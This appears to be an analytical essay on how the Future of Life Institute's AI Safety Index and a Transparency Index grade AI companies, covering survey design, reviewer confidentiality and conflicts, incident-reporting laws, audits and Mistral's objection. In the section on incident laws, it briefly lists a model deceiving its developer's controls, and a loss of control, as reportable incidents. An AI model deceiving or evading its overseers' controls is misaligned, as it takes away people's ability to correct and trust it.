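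The institute will publish every survey answer in full, so it tells companies not to send confidential information, which limits what it can learn. Publication lets outsiders challenge a false answer, but it prevents the institute from reading sensitive records in confidence and publishing only a conclusion, as a rater or auditor might. The survey as printed also lists older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and the grading sheets cover Claude Opus 4.7, so a company that followed the list would have described its testing of the wrong model.

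The institute published the grades in July 2026, about a month after it stopped collecting evidence, so the evidence is much more current than in most hospital ratings. But AI companies replace their products much faster than hospitals change their practices. For example, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, before the grades for GPT-5.5 came out.

Comparing companies in different countries raises a problem similar to comparing hospitals with different patients. American companies often publish voluntary safety promises, while Chinese companies more often follow government rules and draft standards. A reviewer who looked only for voluntary promises would underrate the Chinese companies, so the institute gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain and lets them decide how much credit to give. The published recommendations still describe relying entirely on government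 guidance as "complete passivity" in preparing for highly advanced AI. That is a defensible view of a company's duty, but it is a judgement about who ought to act as well as about how much anyone has done.

The Transparency Index needs less checking because, for most of its indicators, the published document is the evidence. But a company that published a false figure for its energy use would still earn the point. Wan and colleagues also found that companies often describe their safety tests in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them, so readers can know that a company published a result but not whether it is right.

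### Could laws and auditors supply better evidence?

The Future of Life Institute now prints the relevant laws beside its indicators as background for the reviewers, not as a marking scheme. Several of these laws require AI developers to report serious incidents.

| Source of the rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
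| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after establishing it, or having good reason to believe it happened |
| Both state laws | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| The EU's AI Code of Practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it |

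These reports should be more reliable than survey answers, because the authorities that receive them can ask questions. But a rater can use them only if an authority publishes them. There may also be very few, because the state laws count only four kinds of event as critical, such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Another is a model deceiving its developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Most near misses would go unreported, and a company with no reports could be careful or lucky, like the hospital with no objects left inside patients.

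The rules also cover companies unevenly. The EU code is voluntary, and following it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. The three Chinese companies in the Index have taken no public position on the code.

A rater could learn much more from audits, since an auditor can find out whether staff follow a policy before anything goes wrong. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have also agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027, an independent committee of each company's board should review the company's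 compliance, and minimum standards for internal controls are due.

The promise comes from an accord that company leaders signed with President Trump in September. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company will hire its own auditor. New York also let insurers nominate and pay their ratings examiners, but the Attorney General could reject a nominee and received the examiner's reports. The milestones that Reuters lists do not let any official reject an auditor, and they do not require anyone to publish the findings.

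If the companies publish the findings, the Index could use them soon. For example, an auditor could confirm whether Anthropic's safety framework works as the company told the institute it does. The accord covers five of the nine companies in the Index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), so the institute would have only documents and survey answers about the other four. The institute could label each fact in the grading sheets as audited, reported by the company or reported by someone else. Reviewers could then give audited claims more weight without assuming that unaudited ones are false.

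### Can readers recalculate the grades?

A reader who doubts a company's total in the Transparency Index can check it by adding up the points for the 100 indicators. Readers can only partly trace how the AI Safety Index reaches its grades. The Future of Life Institute publishes the full grading sheets, the survey answers and a description of what each letter means in each domain, which is far more evidence than most raters of hospitals or schools publish with their grades. For information sharing, an A requires detailed disclosures that others can verify, while a C means limited or selective disclosure.

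Readers cannot see how the indicators become domain scores, because the institute keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential and lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator counts. A domain score of 1.0 might mean that all the reviewers gave a D, or that half gave a C and half an F. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the experts agree that the company is weak or disagree about whether it has done anything worth crediting.

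One reviewer can also change a company's grade substantially. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) had at least four reviewers grading each domain. If three of four reviewers give a company a B and the fourth gives it an F, the average falls from 3.0 to 2.25, which rounds down to a C.

Confidentiality also makes changes over time harder to interpret. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. A company's score could have changed just because a stricter reviewer replaced a lenient one. Comparing only the grades of reviewers who worked on both editions would remove this effect, but only the institute can do that.

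Reviewers need some protection because a professor who may later want a company's funding, access to its models or jobs for students might grade it more leniently if the company could see who gave each grade. But the institute could publish the grades without names, along with the number of reviewers for each domain. Companies might sometimes guess who gave an unusual grade, so it would be safer to publish only the highest and lowest grade in each domain. The 2024 edition also printed the numerical score behind each domain's letter grade, and restoring those scores to the printed tables would reveal nothing about any individual reviewer.

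Publishing the scorecard has already made one mistake easy to catch. An AFP news agency story carried by NDTV put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, reversing their actual places. The story also contradicted itself, because it correctly placed xAI seventh, "just ahead of" DeepSeek. Anyone could settle the contradiction by opening the scorecard, but most readers of a news story will not, and Z.ai may have lost some credit for its ranking.

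### The institute's own campaigns

The Future of Life Institute's interest is political rather than commercial, since it does not sell AI models and so does not gain customers when a company gets a bad grade. AFP described it as a group that "campaigns against the dangers of AI" in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release on the winter 2025 edition, quoted the institute's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". The institute's website also announces a multimillion-dollar campaign, launched in February 2026, for AI safety rules at state and federal level.

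Some of the Index's criteria are a problem because they measure whether a company agrees with the institute. Having a cause does not in itself disqualify a rater. Leapfrog campaigns for safer hospitals, and someone indifferent to safety would have little reason to spend months reading company policies.

One of the ten indicators for information sharing is endorsement of the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which is also the rater, organised the statement (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) and asked its newsletter readers to sign it. The grading sheet's definition describes the statement as an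 open letter with support from "a broad coalition" and does not mention that the institute organised it.

The institute includes the statement on the grounds that signing it publicly commits a company to restraint. A promise not to build something dangerous is relevant to safety, but a company that supports strict testing and thinks a ban unworkable would get no credit for that under this indicator. Under a neutral version, a company would get credit for any public commitment that states the conditions under which it would stop.

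This indicator has little effect on most of the ranking. If it counts equally with the other nine in its domain, moving from an F to an A would raise a company's overall score by at most about 0.07, which is too little to change Meta's position, for example. But it could have decided fifth place, because Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, while nobody from Alibaba did. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, another indicator in the same domain, and Alibaba did not. The reviewers' grades and weights are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether either fact made the difference.

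Another indicator covers companies' positions on AI safety laws. Under the grading scale for information sharing, a company gets an A for arguing for stronger safety standards in public and to legislators, and an F for undermining regulation. Lobbying is useful evidence when a company tells lawmakers something different about safety from what it tells the public, but weaker evidence when the company openly opposes a bill it considers badly written. If the institute reported lobbying separately, readers who disagree with its views on regulation could still use the other grades.

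The top four companies stay in the same order under almost any weighting of the six domains, so the institute's priorities did not determine which companies lead, at least through the weights. Those priorities have more influence on how bad the whole industry looks. Someone who thinks loss of control over AI is unlikely would reasonably give less weight to existential safety, the domain with the lowest grades, and would conclude that the leading companies are doing somewhat better than a C+.

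Many other criteria come from outside the institute. SaferAI supplied the indicators for safety frameworks, the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative supported the research on whistleblowing, and Stanford and the Center for AI Safety supplied several of the benchmarks. Some of these groups share the institute's concerns, but none set its grades.

### The reviewers' interests

The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Five of the seven are university professors working on machine learning or AI safety. Another, Robert Trager, directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation. None of their biographies lists a job at a rated company.

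The biographies list posts and awards but not grants, consulting fees or shareholdings. According to his biography, Trager regularly advises "government and industry leaders", but it does not name the companies. A reader therefore cannot check whether a reviewer or their employer has received money from the institute or from a company in the Index. Medical journals routinely ask authors to declare such payments. A one-line declaration beside each biography, including "none" where that applies, would give readers this information.

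The reviewers also share a point of view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. The panel judges companies on whether they endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, and at least one reviewer, Stuart Russell, signed it, according to Particle News' *700 leaders urge immediate halt to building superintelligent AI*.

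The reviewers' concern about AI risk is a poor reason to dismiss their grades. People often study AI risk because they think it is serious, and many of the experts who know the companies best work for those companies. A food inspector can worry about food poisoning without being biased against restaurants. But reviewers who strongly agree with each other can miss a shared mistake, such as assuming that a company without a written plan has no plan. The institute could test for this by adding one or two qualified reviewers who think catastrophic risks are overstated. If they ranked the companies in the same order, the ranking would be much harder to attack as ideological.

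Eastland reported that Trump administration officials were sceptical of the groups best suited to assess AI models because of those groups' ideological leanings. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Critics like Sacks can easily point to an indicator that gives companies credit for signing the rater's own statement.

### An author who joined Google

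The Transparency Index had a conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, joined Google in October 2025, two months before the index appeared, and Google was one of the 13 companies in it. Wan and colleagues disclosed this on the first page of their paper. They wrote that the team had finalised every score before Klyman started at Google, that he took no further part, and that Rishi Bommasani, another author, had independently reviewed his contributions.

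This is better than the practice of many raters, and the result gives no reason for suspicion, since Google's score fell by six points from the previous year. The date is still a weakness, because people usually discuss a job for weeks or months before they start it, and the note does not state when those discussions began or whether Klyman scored Google. A stronger rule would take researchers off a company's scores as soon as they discuss a job there, and have someone outside the team review the work they had already done.

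The index limits the harm such a conflict could do, because two people score every indicator and outsiders can check the result. A biased scorer could change the result in a few borderline cases but could not easily give Google 20 undeserved points. A biased reviewer on the AI Safety Index's panel would be much harder to detect, because they could choose weights that suited their bias and nobody would see the grade they gave.

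### What happens to companies that don't answer?

Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey for the AI Safety Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The index records this directly in one indicator, under information sharing, which is the right category for it.

Not answering the survey can also lower a company's grade indirectly, because reviewers have less to read. Sixteen of the survey's 34 questions concern whistleblowing. Meta keeps its full whistleblowing policy private, but it used the survey to describe what the policy covers. If a company with an equally good private policy didn't answer, reviewers would have almost nothing to assess and might conclude that it had no policy.

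Leapfrog gave hospitals that did not respond the lowest score on several measures, but the Future of Life Institute sets no score for missing information. Its grading sheets show "No information found" or "None received", and each reviewer decides how to treat the gap. This approach is more honest about the evidence but makes grades less predictable, since one reviewer may ignore a missing answer while another treats it as a failure.

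The first edition was more precise. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute lowered a company's grade for transparency and communication by one step, such as from a C to a C-, if the company chose not to engage with the survey. It told reviewers about the penalty so that they would not mark the company down again for silence in that domain. One step equals 0.3 or 0.4 points, and the domain was one of six, so the penalty could lower an overall score by at most about 0.07. The smallest gap between neighbouring companies was 0.10, so the penalty did not change any company's rank.

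The 2026 edition has no fixed penalty for not answering the survey, but two companies changed their behaviour between editions, which gives a rough idea of how not answering affects scores. xAI answered the survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) and Meta did not. In summer 2026, Meta answered and xAI did not. The table compares the lower-ranked companies in the two domains that the survey should affect most.

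| Company | Answered in winter 2025? | Answered in summer 2026? | Information sharing | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | Yes | D- to D+ | D to D+ |
| xAI | Yes | No | C to D | D to F |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | C- to D | D to F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | C- to D- | D to F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D+ to D | D+ to D- |

The table shows no sign of a penalty for not answering the survey on the scale of Leapfrog's, though five companies are too few to measure the effect. xAI stopped answering and fell three steps in information sharing and two in governance. DeepSeek, which answered neither time, fell just as far in both domains, and Z.ai fell two steps in each even though it answered both times. Much of the decline must therefore have another cause, such as stricter reviewers or companies publishing less. Meta, which had just begun to answer, was the only one of the five that rose.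 Answering the survey may explain only part of that rise, because reviewers also credited Meta with a fuller safety framework and a change of attitude after new leaders took over.

Even so, participation has grown since 2024, when only two of the six companies, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), answered the questions properly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and took the higher response as proof that they care. They may care more about their rank than about the institute's advice, but that hardly matters to a reader who wants more information, as long as the answers are true.

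The Transparency Index's team compiles its own reports on the most important companies that do not respond, so those companies cannot avoid a bad score by staying silent. Less prominent companies can still decline and go unscored. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score depends considerably on how much effort it puts into the index. That is fair for a measure of openness, because the companies' answers become public.

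### Can a company contest its grade?

The Transparency Index has let companies contest their scores since it began. In 2023 the researchers sent each company its draft scores to rebut before publication. In 2024 they discussed the indicators with company employees over several months, which led companies to publish information they had kept private, relating to 16.6 indicators on average.

England's care regulator normally gives no credit for such late improvements, but an index of openness can, because the public benefits from a disclosure whenever it comes. The procedure is still not an independent appeal, because the researchers who set the score also decide whether to change it. That matters little when the question is whether a company has named its supplier of computing power, but a company might reasonably want someone else to decide a doubtful case, such as whether a description is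 detailed enough.

The AI Safety Index gives companies much less opportunity to correct errors. The method chapter of the 2026 report describes no stage between collecting evidence and grading at which companies check what the staff have written about them. Reviewers received the grading sheets on 3 June, the day the institute stopped collecting evidence. The 2024 method chapter describes no such check either, and that edition came out only two weeks after evidence collection ended. Companies can supply facts through the survey, but they cannot use it to correct mistakes in the sheets. The institute may ask companies about particular facts informally.

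The web page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026) lists an email address for "feedback and corrections", which a company can use after publication. The page gives no deadline for a reply and no information on who decides or whether the institute will publish the correction. Anyone can use the address, so a rival or a member of the public could report an undeserved high grade. This is an advantage over schemes that accept comments only from the rated organisation.

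A check before publication would take little effort. The sheets contain 333 entries, covering nine companies on 37 indicators. If the staff got 98 per cent of them right, about seven would still be wrong. The institute could send each company its own entries, without revealing any grades, and allow ten working days for corrections. It could include the companies that ignored the survey, since correcting a page of facts takes less effort than answering 34 questions.

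Companies also need space to reply to serious accusations. The 2026 summary mentions a "reported link" between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school that killed civilians, but leaves out the company's reply, which appears a few pages later in the introduction. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use did not break the company's rules because a person made the final decision. By contrast, the summary follows US allegations that Chinese companies have military ties with denials from Alibaba and Z.ai. Printing a short reply beside every serious allegation would treat the companies alike.

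### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in 2026, the first time it appeared in the Index, and had to answer through journalists. It told AFP that the institute's framework does not suit how it develops AI. Mistral releases open models, which customers can download and change to build in the safety controls their work requires. It told Axios that the Index penalises this approach, and that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

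Tegmark replied that he was "very disappointed" to see Mistral last, given Europe's leading role in AI safety, and that the institute had "reached out many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey. Mistral therefore had a chance to provide evidence, but the reply does not answer the objection, because a company can ignore a survey and still be right that the criteria are unfair.

Part of the objection is sound. One indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on their own data). A developer that releases its model weights cannot reliably prevent that. Reviewers in 2024 criticised Meta for releasing weights, and one of the winter 2025 recommendations was that it be more cautious. The companies that NDTV's story identifies as makers of open models, Mistral and the three Chinese developers, all finished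 in the bottom five.

However, the fine-tuning indicator, one of nine in its domain, cannot explain Mistral's place. With equal weights, raising Mistral from an F to an A on it would add about 0.07 to its overall score of 0.33, leaving it below DeepSeek's 0.47. Most of the other criteria apply equally to open developers. Mistral could test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, publish a whistleblowing policy and explain who can stop a release. It also signed an international commitment, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish a safety framework, but according to the grading sheets it has not done so.

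Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, because the developer cannot take it back once people have downloaded it. Customers can add controls, as Mistral points out, but they can also remove them. The institute could address the fair part of the objection by marking the fine-tuning indicator as not applicable to open models and adding one for what the developer did before release to make misuse harder. It could also give credit for the outside scrutiny that Mistral says open models make possible, but only when researchers actually use their access to the weights to find and report faults.
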